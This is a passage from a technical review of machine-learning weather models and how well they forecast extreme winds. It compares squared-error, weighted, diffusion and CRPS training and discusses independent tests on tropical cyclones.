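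Giving rare weather more weight during training doesn't always improve the detection of extremes. *TailWeather* (2026) used this weighting to train a small network that corrects finished FourCastNet forecasts. The correction reduced the RMSE of 10-metre wind by 30–55% at day 7. Yet the detection of extremes became worse for every hazard, lead time and test year, for reasons the experiment did not establish. For extreme wind one day ahead, the SEDI fell by as much as 0.45.

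Damping can lower a forecast's RMSE by at most 29% if the forecast has realistic variability, no systematic error, and no negative correlation with the truth. The reported reduction was larger, so the original forecasts must have had other large errors, such as a bias or too much variability. Removing those errors could improve the average score while also weakening real extremes.

### DaYu-TC's combined approach

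*DaYu-TC*, from November 2026, combines several of these ideas in a system for tropical cyclones. Its global model has a quarter-degree grid, and a regional model with a 0.1-degree grid covers the western North Pacific. The developers trained the global model on absolute error for 25 passes through the data, then for five passes on a loss with four parts:

$$L=L_{\text{field}}+0.03\,L_{\text{grad}}+0.02\,L_{\text{ext}}+0.02\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

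L_field is absolute error with more weight where winds are strong or pressure is low. L_grad penalises errors in the gradients of surface wind and pressure. L_ext compares the most extreme values in the forecast and the truth, using the top 64 grid points so that a slightly misplaced peak has less effect. L_aux trains an extra network output, removed after training, to recognise strong winds, low pressure and storm centres. Five more passes of multi-step training followed.

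In five-day forecasts for 2023, the global model's extreme wind anomalies were still 24–27% weaker than ERA5's. Those of GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather were a further 0.7–3.5 percentage points weaker, and FengWu's a further 7.5–8.9 points. Not all of the remaining shortfall comes from smoothing, because the developers selected places where ERA5 was extreme. If forecast and ERA5 values are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, a forecast with the same variance as ERA5 would average 20% too weak in those places, and one damped to minimize mean squared error would average 36% too weak.

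For 16 western North Pacific cyclones, the global model's typical error in maximum wind, measured against storm records, was still about 24 m/s from day 3 to day 5. At day 5, its error was 6–22% lower than those of the other four models. Adding the regional model lowered the error by another 22–33%, depending on lead time. At day 3, the full system's error was 16.6 m/s, 12% lower than that of HRES.

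These results don't isolate the effect of the loss function. The developers switched on new parts of the network at the same time as the extreme-focused loss, and the regional model has a finer grid, different training data and extra examples of cyclones. The regional model also reduced the maximum-wind errors of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu by 23–29% without retraining, so much of the system's advantage doesn't depend on how its own global model was trained. The regional model's extreme-focused loss may still have contributed.

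The system can also produce winds stronger than those in its training data. In a five-day forecast of typhoon Koinu, the maximum wind was 4.9 m/s below the value in the storm record, while the ECMWF analysis for the same time was 13.8 m/s below it. The developers suggest that the regional model, which started from the global model's weights, may have learned from strong storms in other regions. A loss that pushes winds towards the extremes could also have compensated for the weak winds in the analyses, and one storm is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

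### More variation or stronger winds

AMSE and weighted losses can both raise a storm's forecast peak wind, but they change the rest of the field differently. AMSE strengthens the crests and troughs of a wave alike, so it doesn't favor strong winds over weak ones. Weighting high winds raises the forecast wind wherever a storm is possible, but doesn't require the forecast to have a sharp boundary between the storm and its surroundings.

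In the four-cell example, the true winds always add up to 60 m/s. With a weight of 50 on storm winds, the best forecast adds up to about 115 m/s because it puts nearly the full storm in every cell. Under AMSE, one full-strength storm in a guessed cell scores better than a flat forecast of 15 m/s. If a flat field has a coherence of zero, the guess and the flat forecast have losses of 600 and 900, compared with 600 and 300 under squared error. Both forecasts have the correct total.

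However, AMSE does not favor a storm over other patterns with the same power at each scale. A forecast of 20 m/s in three cells and no wind in the fourth is one such pattern, and it also scores 600 on average. Where nothing about a pattern is predictable, AMSE rewards the right amount of variation but not a realistic arrangement of it. A network trained with AMSE must learn what storms look like from shorter lead times, where it can still predict their structure.

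Neither approach lets the network predict which cell the storm will hit, because the starting data do not contain that information. A loss function only determines how the network turns the available information into a single forecast. Training with a different loss can help the network use that information better, which might raise coherence somewhat. Once the network has used all the information in the starting data, strengthening the forecast's features further also strengthens those in the wrong places. This raises the average squared error, which is why sharper forecasts usually score worse.

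Similar tradeoffs arise when the forecast is a probability distribution. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that leading statistical and machine-learning methods gave unreliable probabilities for extreme wind speeds. Training with more emphasis on the extremes made those probabilities more reliable but the ones for ordinary winds less reliable.

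For a single forecast, the choice of loss function depends on how the forecast will be used. AMSE suits users who need a realistic wind field, for example to run a regional model inside it. A weighted loss may suit a warning service that accepts more false alarms to miss fewer storms. In the four-cell case, though, neither forecast shows that the storm's location is uncertain. The AMSE forecast puts the storm in one of four equally likely cells, and the heavily weighted forecast puts storms in all four when only one will occur.

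## Models that generate many sharp forecasts

A large set of forecasts can show that a storm is equally likely to hit any of four cells, which no single forecast can do. Suppose 100 forecasts each contain one storm of 30 m/s, and about 25 of them put it in each cell. Each forecast looks like real weather, and the share of forecasts with a storm in a given cell is the probability of a storm there. But the average of all 100 is the flat 15 m/s that squared-error training produces.

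### One plausible future at a time

Probabilistic models create such ensembles by drawing each member at random from the futures that the starting data leave possible. In a rollout, the model draws one possible next state, takes it as new input and draws again. The probability of a whole forecast of T steps is the product of the single-step probabilities:

$$P(s_1,\dots,s_T)=P(s_1\,|\,s_0,s_{-1})\times P(s_2\,|\,s_1,s_0)\times\dots\times P(s_T\,|\,s_{T-1},s_{T-2})$$

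Here s₀ and s₋₁ are the two starting states, and each new state depends on the two before it.

A chain of random draws remains correct in a nonlinear system, unlike a chain of averages. In the earlier toy system, two members that start at 1 and 3 reach 1 and 9, and their average, 5, is correct.

Running a squared-error model from many slightly different starting states doesn't produce sharp forecasts, because the model still smooths every run. *GenCast*, the paper on Google DeepMind's ensemble model of the same name, reports a test of this approach with GraphCast. The resulting ensemble was consistently overconfident and had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in only 27% of comparisons. The share fell to 7% when the score was computed on the highest value within an area, which depends on sharp peaks. GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble in 97.6% of these area-maximum comparisons.

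### How a diffusion model turns noise into weather

GenCast is a diffusion model, a type of network also used to generate images, and is trained to remove noise. Each training example consists of two consecutive ERA5 states and the change in the weather over the next 12 hours. Training adds random noise of a known strength to that change. The network receives the noisy change, the two states and the noise strength, and estimates the clean change. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate.

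To make a forecast, the program runs the process in reverse:

1. It starts with a field of pure noise, about 80 times as strong as a typical change in the weather.
2. The network estimates the clean change hidden in the noise.
3. The program moves the noisy field part of the way towards the estimate, which lowers the noise to the next level.
4. It repeats this over 20 noise levels, which takes 39 calls to the network.
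5. It adds the finished change to the present state to get the weather 12 hours later.

Thirty of these 12-hour steps make a 15-day forecast. New random noise gives a new member.

It may seem odd that a squared-error loss can produce sharp forecasts here. The network does learn a conditional mean, but one that also depends on the noisy field, and the possible outcomes narrow as the noise falls. Suppose the wind at one point will be either 10 or 30 m/s, with equal probability. If the noisy value is y and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the estimate with the lowest squared error is

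$$\hat{x}=20+10\tanh\!\left(\frac{10\,(y-20)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The table shows one draw that starts from a noisy value of 70 m/s. At each step, a simplified sampling rule shrinks the difference between the noisy value and the estimate in proportion to the noise level.

| Noise level (m/s) | Noisy value (m/s) | Estimate (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.0 | 20.5 |
| 30 | 35.3 | 21.7 |
| 10 | 26.2 | 25.5 |
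| 3 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| 0 | 30.0 | – |

The first estimate is slightly above 20 m/s, the smooth forecast, because the noisy value contains almost no information about the outcome. A squared-error model would give this estimate as its forecast. The diffusion model moves the noisy value only part of the way towards the estimate, then estimates again. The estimates rise with each step until 30 m/s is the only plausible outcome left. A start at −30 m/s would end at 10 m/s in the same way. Half of all starting values lead to 10 m/s and half to 30 m/s, and none leads to 20 m/s.

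The network estimates all grid points in the weather field together. Once the partly denoised field contains a storm in one place, the estimates for the surrounding points have to fit that storm. GenCast's training used only single 12-hour steps, so it never included the rollouts that encourage smoothing in squared-error models.

### GenCast's winds and cyclones

GenCast's developers tested it on forecasts from 2019 and first published the results in December 2023. For typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019, individual members were sharp 1 and 15 days ahead, with power spectra close to ERA5's. The average of 50 members was blurred, much like GraphCast's single forecast. GenCast's wind speeds had very little bias, while GraphCast's were much too low. Each GenCast member has a definite wind direction, so the two wind components don't partly cancel as they do in an average.

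GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble in 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. It also had significantly better Brier scores for 10-metre winds above the 99th, 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles for the place and season. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). In a simplified test of power forecasts for 5,344 wind farms, GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better than the ensemble's in the first two days and remained significantly better up to day 10.

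The developers measured the relative economic value of GenCast's tropical cyclone forecasts. This value is 0 for a forecast based only on past frequencies and 1 for a perfect forecast. For users whose protection costs 1% of the loss it prevents, GenCast's value was 11% higher than that of ECMWF's ensemble at day 1, 38% higher at day 3 and 106% higher at day 5. The test covers only cyclone tracks, so it doesn't measure whether the forecast winds were strong enough.

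GenCast's developers scored it against ERA5 but scored the physics-based ensemble against ECMWF's own analysis, so GenCast only needed to reproduce ERA5's weaker storm winds to score well. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) later scored both against ECMWF's analyses for 2023, using a version of GenCast fine-tuned on those analyses. GenCast kept its overall advantage, though the fine-tuned version's spread matched its errors slightly less well.

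A model can have a good CRPS and still get the peak wind wrong. In an independent benchmark, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), GenCast had a better CRPS around tropical cyclones but a larger bias in peak wind.

### Sharpening a finished forecast

*FuXi-Extreme* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, October 2023) uses diffusion for a narrower task, adding detail to surface forecasts. It leaves the FuXi network for days 0–5 unchanged and adds a diffusion network trained on ERA5 data for 2012–2017. The diffusion network takes FuXi's smooth forecast and its lead time and generates sharper versions of five surface variables, including the two components of the 10-metre wind.

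In tests on 2018 data, the added detail helped more with stronger winds. It barely changed the detection score (SEDI) for winds above the 90th percentile. Above the 99.5th percentile, FuXi alone did worse than HRES, while FuXi-Extreme did better than both throughout the five days. FuXi-Extreme also had the best overall threat scores for fixed wind thresholds from 13.9 to 32.7 m/s. The threat score also penalises false alarms, so the improvement didn't come simply from forecasting strong winds more often.

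All of these scores treat ERA5 as the truth. When Zhong and colleagues compared tropical cyclone forecasts with storm records instead, FuXi and FuXi-Extreme predicted the tracks better than HRES but the intensity worse. Only five storms from 2018 met their criteria, too few to measure the shortfall reliably. Still, a network that learns to turn smooth fields into ERA5 fields should restore storms only to their strength in ERA5. Messori and colleagues cite the study as a case where choosing storm records over ERA5 may reverse the conclusion about cyclone intensity.

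### Diffusion in a single call

The main practical drawback of diffusion is the number of network calls. GenCast needs 1,170 for one 15-day forecast. Multi-step training also takes a great deal of computation, because the training algorithm has to trace errors back through every call.

*Swift* (Stock, Arcomano and Kotamarthi, 2025) reduces the process to one call per forecast step by using a consistency model. In the example above, a diffusion model goes from 70 to 30 m/s in several small steps, while a consistency model learns to jump there directly. During training, its outputs for neighbouring noise levels on the same path must agree, and when no noise is left, the output must equal the input. Together these rules link pure noise to a finished weather state.

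Swift runs 39 times faster than its developers' diffusion baseline, which made it practical to fine-tune the model on rollouts of up to eight steps, with CRPS as the loss. Without this fine-tuning, the model accumulated more error. The fine-tuned model had skill competitive with ECMWF's ensemble and remained stable for 75 days. However, its grid points are about 155 km apart at the equator, which is too coarse to resolve the core of a tropical cyclone or a narrow band of storm winds, so Swift has so far provided little evidence about peak winds.

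### CRPS as a training loss

Other developers skip denoising altogether and train a network directly on CRPS. For an ensemble whose members have the distribution of X, and an actual wind y, the score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where X and X′ are two independent members. The first term is the average error of the members. The second is half the average difference between them, which rewards spread. Lower scores are better.

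The table gives the expected score of each of five forecasts when the wind is equally likely to be 10 or 30 m/s. Where a forecast has two values, half of its members predict each one.

| Forecast (m/s) | Average error | Half the average difference | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 or 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 or 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 or 35 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

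The smooth forecast of 20 m/s scores 10, no better than a sharp guess. The correct distribution scores 5, and ensembles with too little or too much spread score worse. A network can therefore lower its loss by producing full-strength members that differ from one another, whereas squared error would push them all towards 20 m/s.

An ordinary network always gives the same output for the same input, so developers add random numbers as an extra input so that members can differ. If these numbers don't affect the output, all members are identical and the expected score stays at 10. If the network learns to forecast 10 m/s for half of the random inputs and 30 m/s for the other half, the expected score falls to 5. The random numbers contain no information about the weather, but the network learns during training to turn them into plausible differences between forecasts.

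Two members per training example are enough. For a pair x₁ and x₂, the version of the score that corrects for the small ensemble, known as the fair CRPS, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\big)$$

With two independent members from the correct distribution, the score is 20 when both have the wrong value and 0 otherwise. Both are wrong a quarter of the time, so the average is again 5.

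With two members, the fair score is 0 whenever one member exactly equals the truth, however wrong the other is. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with an "almost fair" CRPS, which subtracts slightly less for the spread between members. With the paper's settings, if the second member is 20 m/s from the truth, the score is 0.25 m/s instead of 0.

CRPS also changes the effect of multi-step training. Even three days ahead, a model gets the best expected CRPS by producing the correct distribution, whose members are as strong as real weather. Developers can therefore train on longer rollouts without the incentive to smooth that squared error creates.

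### Three ways to add randomness

AIFS-ENS (the ensemble version of AIFS), FGN from Google DeepMind, and FourCastNet 3 from NVIDIA all use this approach. They differ mainly in the form of the random input and in what the loss covers.

| | AIFS-ENS | FGN | FourCastNet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input at each step | Separate numbers at every point of the internal grid | 32 numbers shared by the whole globe | Random fields with several length and time scales |
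| Training score | CRPS at single points | CRPS at single points | CRPS at single points and for wave patterns |
| Separately trained networks | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Members per training example | 2 | 2 | 16 in the first stage |

The AIFS-ENS column describes the quarter-degree design that Lang, Alexe and colleagues published in 2024, before the model became operational.

An ensemble can get the best possible score at each point even if its maps are unrealistic. In the four-cell example, suppose each ensemble member has an independent 25% chance of a storm in each cell. Every cell then has the correct distribution, so the CRPS is optimal. But 32% of the members contain no storm and 26% contain two or more, although every member should contain exactly one. Random differences between neighbouring points also add small-scale noise, the opposite of smoothing.

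FGN reduces this risk by limiting the random input to 32 numbers. These influence every layer of the network in the same way everywhere on the globe, and together must account for all the variation in the 87 million values of each output state. Alet and colleagues suggest that the easiest way for the network to get every single point right is then to learn how the points vary together. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a network could also score perfectly at every point by using one shared number to put storms in all four cells a quarter of the time and in none of them otherwise.

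FGN uses random numbers to represent the different outcomes that the starting state leaves possible. It also uses four networks, each supplying 14 of the 56 members, to represent the uncertainty that comes from limited data and imperfect training.

*FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) accounts for spatial structure in the loss by also applying CRPS to the strengths of the wave patterns, at all wavelengths, that make up the global field. Turning separate points on or off at random changes those patterns, which now raises the loss. The model also predicts the next state directly, because its developers found that this limits the build-up of fine-scale noise.

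### Spectra, extreme winds and long forecasts

Most evidence on these models comes from their developers' own tests, and the strongest evidence concerns smoothing. Lang, Alexe and colleagues compared the CRPS-trained AIFS with the squared-error version. Both use ERA5 and broadly the same type of network. In 850 hPa wind, the squared-error version visibly lost detail between day 1 and day 10, but the members of the CRPS version did not. The power spectrum of temperature showed the same difference. The developers trained the CRPS version on rollouts of up to three days, so multi-step training doesn't inevitably remove fine detail. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the CRPS version also has a random input and a different way of carrying the present state forward.

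That second change was necessary because the first CRPS version developed too much small-scale variation in 500 hPa height, and the excess spread to larger scales as the forecast went on. AIFS adds a predicted change to the present state, which allows the residual leakage described earlier. The developers now coarsen the present state to a grid of about 300 km before adding the change, so the network has to recreate the finer detail each time. A slight excess remained in 500 hPa height, but it hardly grew with lead time.

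Between February and September 2024, the CRPS of this model was typically 5–20% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for variables below about 16 km. It was also better for most surface variables, including when Lang, Alexe and colleagues checked the forecasts against weather station data. They did not test storm intensity separately. The spread of most surface variables was considerably smaller than in the physics-based ensemble, which could make the model underestimate the probability of extreme winds, but the test doesn't establish that it does.

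FGN's tests provide more evidence about strong winds. Alet and colleagues compared it with GenCast on 2023 data, using ECMWF's analyses as both the starting states and the truth. FGN's CRPS was better in 99.9% of comparisons, by 6.5% on average. For 10-metre wind speed, the improvement was about 10% at short lead times and 1–2% at long ones. FGN's warnings of winds above the 99.99th percentile also had higher economic value than GenCast's at days 1, 5 and 7. When the developers scored forecasts of the highest value within an area, FGN did better than GenCast in 99% of comparisons.

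FGN's forecasts kept their small-scale power even at day 15. At lead times between 3 and 5.5 days, its average tropical cyclone tracks were about as accurate as GenCast's at lead times one day shorter. Part of this gain comes from FGN's six-hour steps, which make storms easier to follow than GenCast's twelve-hour steps. The published tests don't measure cyclone intensity. An experimental extension trained to predict cyclones directly did substantially better on tracks, intensity and size in the developers' internal tests. This suggests that a storm's peak wind may need its own training target even in a model that produces sharp fields.

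In forecasts for 2020, FourCastNet 3 had nearly the same CRPS as GenCast, and both beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At day 15, the power in its members was within 20% of ERA5's at all wavelengths, so their amplitudes were between about 0.89 and 1.10 times ERA5's. Its spectra showed no apparent decline after 30 days, and its forecasts remained stable for 60 days. Bonev and colleagues also show a forecast of storm Dennis, which crossed Ireland and Britain in February 2020. The forecast winds about 1.5 km up had realistic strength and fitted the pressure field. This is encouraging because wind and pressure were mismatched in earlier models, but it is only one storm, and the developers chose it.

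Realistic spectra after several weeks show that a model can run for hundreds of steps without gradually blurring the fields. This doesn't mean it can forecast individual storms that far ahead. By then, the members should differ almost as much as randomly chosen days from the same season.

### Control of fine detail

The remaining faults in these models are mostly excess detail. GenCast's spectrum has a bump near the smallest scales its grid can represent, which *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* attributes to aliasing from its coarser internal mesh. Some of FGN's humidity fields contain a honeycomb pattern that matches its mesh, and its 500 hPa height has extra power at wavelengths of about 100 km. One of FGN's original four networks also produced unstable forecasts. The developers noticed this in the spectra and trained a replacement.

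CRPS at single points detects this kind of fault poorly. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) demonstrated this in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, using sine waves in random positions. When they forecast a wave of one length with waves of other lengths, the point-by-point score was the same for every length. A score that separated the field into three ranges of scale was best for the true wavelength.

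They then tested a two-scale version of this loss in AIFS. It separately scores a smoothed copy of each field and the detail that smoothing removes. Forecasts for every day of 2019 had nearly identical CRPS with the old and new losses, including for 850 hPa wind speed. But the new loss removed much of the excess variation in 500 hPa height at 12 hours. The effect on 850 hPa temperature was smaller, and some mismatch remained at the finest scales. Because both versions shared the same first training stage, this experiment isolates the effect of the loss better than a comparison of finished models.

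A spectral term helps only at the scales it covers. NeuralGCM's loss includes CRPS for waves down to about 500 km, but Bonev and colleagues found significant blurring at finer scales. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that a spectral term let its model use many random inputs without FGN's restriction or the almost fair score. Limiting the random input therefore seems to be one of several workable solutions.

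Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel point out that developers of diffusion models can also control how much training and sampling to devote to each spatial scale, by choosing how much to devote to each noise level. Noise hides small-scale detail first, because weather fields vary much less at small scales than at large ones. The model therefore forms the large-scale pattern at high noise levels and the fine detail at low ones.

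### What sharp ensembles cost

CRPS-trained models need only one network call per step, so they take much less compute to run than GenCast. The table shows the compute needed for a single 15-day member on a quarter-degree grid.

| Model | Network calls | Time | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 1,170 | 8 minutes | Google TPU v5 |
| AIFS-ENS | 60 | 4 minutes | NVIDIA A100 |
| FGN | 60 | Just under 1 minute | Google TPU v5p |
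| FourCastNet 3 | 60 | 1 minute | NVIDIA H100 |

These times come from different processors, and the AIFS figure includes reading and writing data, so small differences mean little. Bonev and colleagues estimate that a physics-based ECMWF forecast takes about an hour on 96 processors, though it uses a finer grid.

Faster models make it practical to run larger ensembles, which are less likely to miss rare extreme winds. If a destructive storm has a 2% chance of occurring, a perfect 50-member ensemble contains no such storm 36% of the time, while a perfect 500-member ensemble almost always contains at least one. But a larger ensemble doesn't help if the model makes every storm too weak.

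Training compute doesn't follow the same order. GenCast trained for about 5 days on 32 processors, or roughly 160 processor-days. FGN's four networks took 1,960 processor-days in total, and the first stage of FourCastNet 3 alone took about 3,300. CRPS training needs at least two forecasts per example, and both models also used large networks and were trained on rollouts. However, *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) describes Astra, a CRPS model trained with about a tenth of GenCast's compute. Its accuracy was similar to GenCast's, and it produced 50 forecasts of 15 days each in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

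The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from HRRRCast, a regional model that its developers trained once with diffusion and once with CRPS. According to *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, the diffusion version produced sharper and more coherent storms, but its members were too similar to one another for most variables and lead times. The spread of the CRPS version matched its errors much better. The diffusion version may therefore be more useful for seeing what a storm might look like, and the CRPS version for estimating the probability of damaging winds.

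*Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) combines the two approaches by training diffusion models on scores that reward a realistic spread. With each of two network designs, this gave more accurate ensemble tracks for hurricanes Ian and Michael than CRPS training alone. The comparison covers only these two storms' positions, so it doesn't show whether the combination also improves forecasts of their winds.

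## Independent tests and operational use of the ensemble models

In most published tests of ensemble models, the models' own developers chose the years, scores and example storms. In October 2026, Nathan Chalumeau and colleagues at INRIA, Sorbonne University and the insurer AXA published an independent test, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, which compares GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones from all ocean basins.

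### 178 tropical cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms whose sustained wind reached at least 33 m/s (hurricane strength). They used 15-day forecasts with 49 or 50 members per model. The forecasts started about 12 hours before the first recorded wind, so the models usually had to develop the storm as well as move it.

The tests on 125 storms from 2021–2023 used versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5, and compared their wind fields with ERA5. The tests on 53 storms from 2025 used FGN and the operational GenCast. Google DeepMind had fine-tuned both models on ECMWF's operational analyses, so their wind fields were compared with those analyses. In both periods, the true storm positions came from storm records.

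Track tests usually measure the distance from the ensemble's average position to the real storm. For typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the physics-based members split into several clusters, which an average position can't represent. Chalumeau and colleagues instead turned the positions x₁ to x_M of the M members into a smooth probability map and scored its density at the storm's true position y:

$$\text{score}=-\log\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}K(y-x_m)\right]$$

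K is a bell-shaped bump centred on each member's position, and lower scores are better.

| Period | Comparison | Share of storms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 (106 storms) | GenCast better than the physics-based ensemble | 68% |
| | FourCastNet 3 better than the physics-based ensemble | 58% |
| | GenCast better than FourCastNet 3 | 62% |
| 2025 (41 storms) | FGN better than the physics-based ensemble | About 90% |
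| | GenCast better than the physics-based ensemble | 78% |
| | FGN better than GenCast | 61% |

The average scores for 2025 imply that FGN assigned the true position about 2.5 times the probability density that the physics-based ensemble did. In 2021–2023, GenCast assigned it only 1.2 times the ensemble's density. FGN's lead over GenCast is less certain, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that favourable to FGN about one time in ten.

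These scores include only members in which a tracking program found the storm, and only storms with enough such members. In 2025 the program found the storm in 79% of FGN's members, 78% of GenCast's and 66% of the physics-based members. But every storm in the sample became a hurricane, so a model would not be penalized for developing too many storms.

FGN also placed the strongest winds most accurately at nearly all lead times, followed by GenCast and then the physics-based ensemble. For each model, the researchers marked the area where winds were in the top 10% of that model's own values, then compared it with the area marked in the same way in the analyses. A model whose only error was making all winds 20% too weak would still mark the right area, so the test does not measure wind strength.

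The order reversed for peak wind. The researchers took each member's highest 10-metre wind in a fixed region around the storm's track and averaged these peaks. The peaks from FGN and GenCast were too weak by similar amounts at short and intermediate lead times, while those from the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the analyses. The shortfall shrank at longer lead times, perhaps partly because many of the storms had dissipated by then. Since the analyses underestimate hurricane winds, the shortfall against the real storms must be larger.

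### Why winds stay weak in sharp forecasts

The researchers found each member's peak before they averaged, so averaging misplaced storms can't explain this bias. At small scales, the power in GenCast's global 10-metre winds was close to that of the operational analyses, and FGN's was above it, so the members weren't generally smooth. The grid doesn't explain the bias either, because the analyses had stronger peaks on the same quarter-degree grid.

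The choice of storms probably accounts for some of the shortfall. The forecasts started before the storms had developed, and the sample includes only storms that became hurricanes. Even a perfect ensemble would include members in which the storm stayed weak, and these would lower the average peak. But the physics-based ensemble was tested on the same storms and came much closer to the analyses, so I doubt selection explains most of the difference.

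The training data are a more likely cause of the weak winds. CRPS and diffusion training both reward a model for reproducing the range of outcomes in its data, and storm winds in ERA5 are too weak. A model can therefore reproduce that range perfectly, without any smoothing, and still forecast hurricanes that are too weak.

FGN and GenCast were fine-tuned on operational analyses, which have stronger storms than ERA5, but the peak winds and central pressures of their storms remained closer to those in ERA5. Their small-scale spectra were closer to those of the operational analyses. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed the forecasts' overall small-scale variability more than the strength of their storms. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations, so they contribute little to a global spectrum or a globally averaged loss.

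Fine-tuning is also short. According to the supplement to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a close relative of FGN received 500,000 updates on ERA5 alone, then 75,000 across all later stages. By the end, the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network, had fallen to a thousandth of its initial value. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that a resemblance to ERA5 doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the bias. Their two test periods involved different storms and model versions, so they can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

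Although the forecast storms were too weak, the deeper ones had stronger winds almost as reliably as in the analyses. Across members and storms, the rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the analyses. The forecasts of storm Ciarán, by contrast, had the right pressure but winds that were too weak. However, rank correlation ignores size, so a model that halved every peak wind would get the same value.

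For warnings, an ensemble's spread matters as much as its average. In 2025, the wind in the analyses fell outside the range of FGN's and GenCast's members too often, and more often above that range than below it. Both ensembles would therefore tend to underestimate the probability of the strongest winds.

### A realistic spectrum with unrealistic energy changes

A spectrum shows how much energy the wind has at each scale at one moment, but not how the energy got there. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined how the spectrum changes during a forecast. They analysed five-day forecasts from 50-member ensembles of GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, comparing winds at 500 hPa with those in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

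In the physics-based ensemble, small scales lost energy over the forecast while the very largest gained it. The researchers interpret this as upscale transfer, in which small motions feed larger ones. All four data-driven ensembles behaved similarly at wavelengths above about 800 km. At shorter wavelengths they differed:

| Model | Amount of small-scale energy | Change during the forecast |
|---|---|---|
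| GenCast, AIFS-ENS | Realistic | Rises |
| FourCastNet 3 | Realistic | Near zero, with a false peak at about 400 km |
| NeuralGCM | Too low below about 570 km | Falls, but less than in the physics-based ensemble |

A simple energy budget explains how a model can have the right spectrum for the wrong reasons. At wavenumber k, the energy E changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE_k}{dt}=T_k+S_k-D_k$$

where T is the net transfer from other scales, S the supply from sources such as thunderstorms, and D the loss to friction. Suppose thunderstorms give the short waves 5 units of energy a day, friction removes 1, and the other 4 pass to larger scales. The energy of the short waves stays constant. It would also stay constant in a network that simply redrew the right amount of fine detail at every step, with no transfer at all. The two spectra would be identical, but only in the first case would the thunderstorms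 strengthen the larger circulation.

Chen and colleagues measured the total change in energy, not the transfer T in the same budget, so some of the small-scale loss in the physics-based ensemble could be due to friction or to the fading of noise deliberately added to its starting states. Their results are good evidence that energy evolves differently in the models, but weaker evidence about where it goes.

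Chen and colleagues suggest that the kind of random input matters. GenCast and AIFS-ENS, which gained small-scale energy, use noise that is independent from point to point, while FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM use spatially correlated noise. The models differ in many other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

The study also tested whether the models reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny differences between forecasts. At a wavelength of about 400 km, the spread among NeuralGCM's members, measured as energy, started at less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's and did not grow as expected. The other three models started with about as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread had already reached its limit at that scale. The test therefore can't show whether small differences would grow properly in those three models.

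All of these results come from a single starting date, 26 June 2021, which the researchers chose for its strong thunderstorms over North America. The study used a one-degree grid and winds about 5.5 km up. A faulty exchange of energy between scales could plausibly affect how a cyclone intensifies, but the study did not measure storm winds.

### A model that learns from storm records

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, published in *Nature* in August 2026, is a version of FGN with extra outputs for tropical cyclones. It avoids the weak winds in ERA5 by forecasting a storm's peak wind separately from the wind field. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms in IBTrACS, the international archive of tropical cyclones.

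The method has three steps:

1. The developers turn each storm record into maps. One map shows where a cyclone exists, as a bell-shaped patch around the recorded centre. Others hold the storm's maximum wind, central pressure and the extent of its strong winds.
2. The network learns to predict these maps together with the next state of the global weather, using CRPS as the loss.
3. During a forecast, a tracking program follows the patches from step to step and reads the storm's properties at its centre.

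The network learns maximum wind directly from the one-minute winds in US storm records. But each forecast step uses only the two previous weather states as input, so the predicted storm properties don't affect later steps. A referee in the paper's peer review file therefore described the cyclone tracker as a diagnostic attached to a global model. The tracker could predict a Category 5 hurricane while the model's wind map shows a much weaker one.

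Two experiments on storms from 2023 show that the improvement in intensity came from the model's new direct storm outputs, not from stronger storms in its weather fields. The developers first compared models trained with and without storm records, estimating intensity from the forecast pressure field in both cases. Training on storm records slightly improved tracks between about five and seven days ahead but made almost no difference to intensity. When the developers then switched to the direct storm outputs of the network trained on those records, intensity forecasts consistently improved.

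GenCast's raw 10-metre winds were much too weak, so the developers estimated maximum wind from central pressure with a fitted formula. This substantially reduced the bias and the typical error without changing the network.

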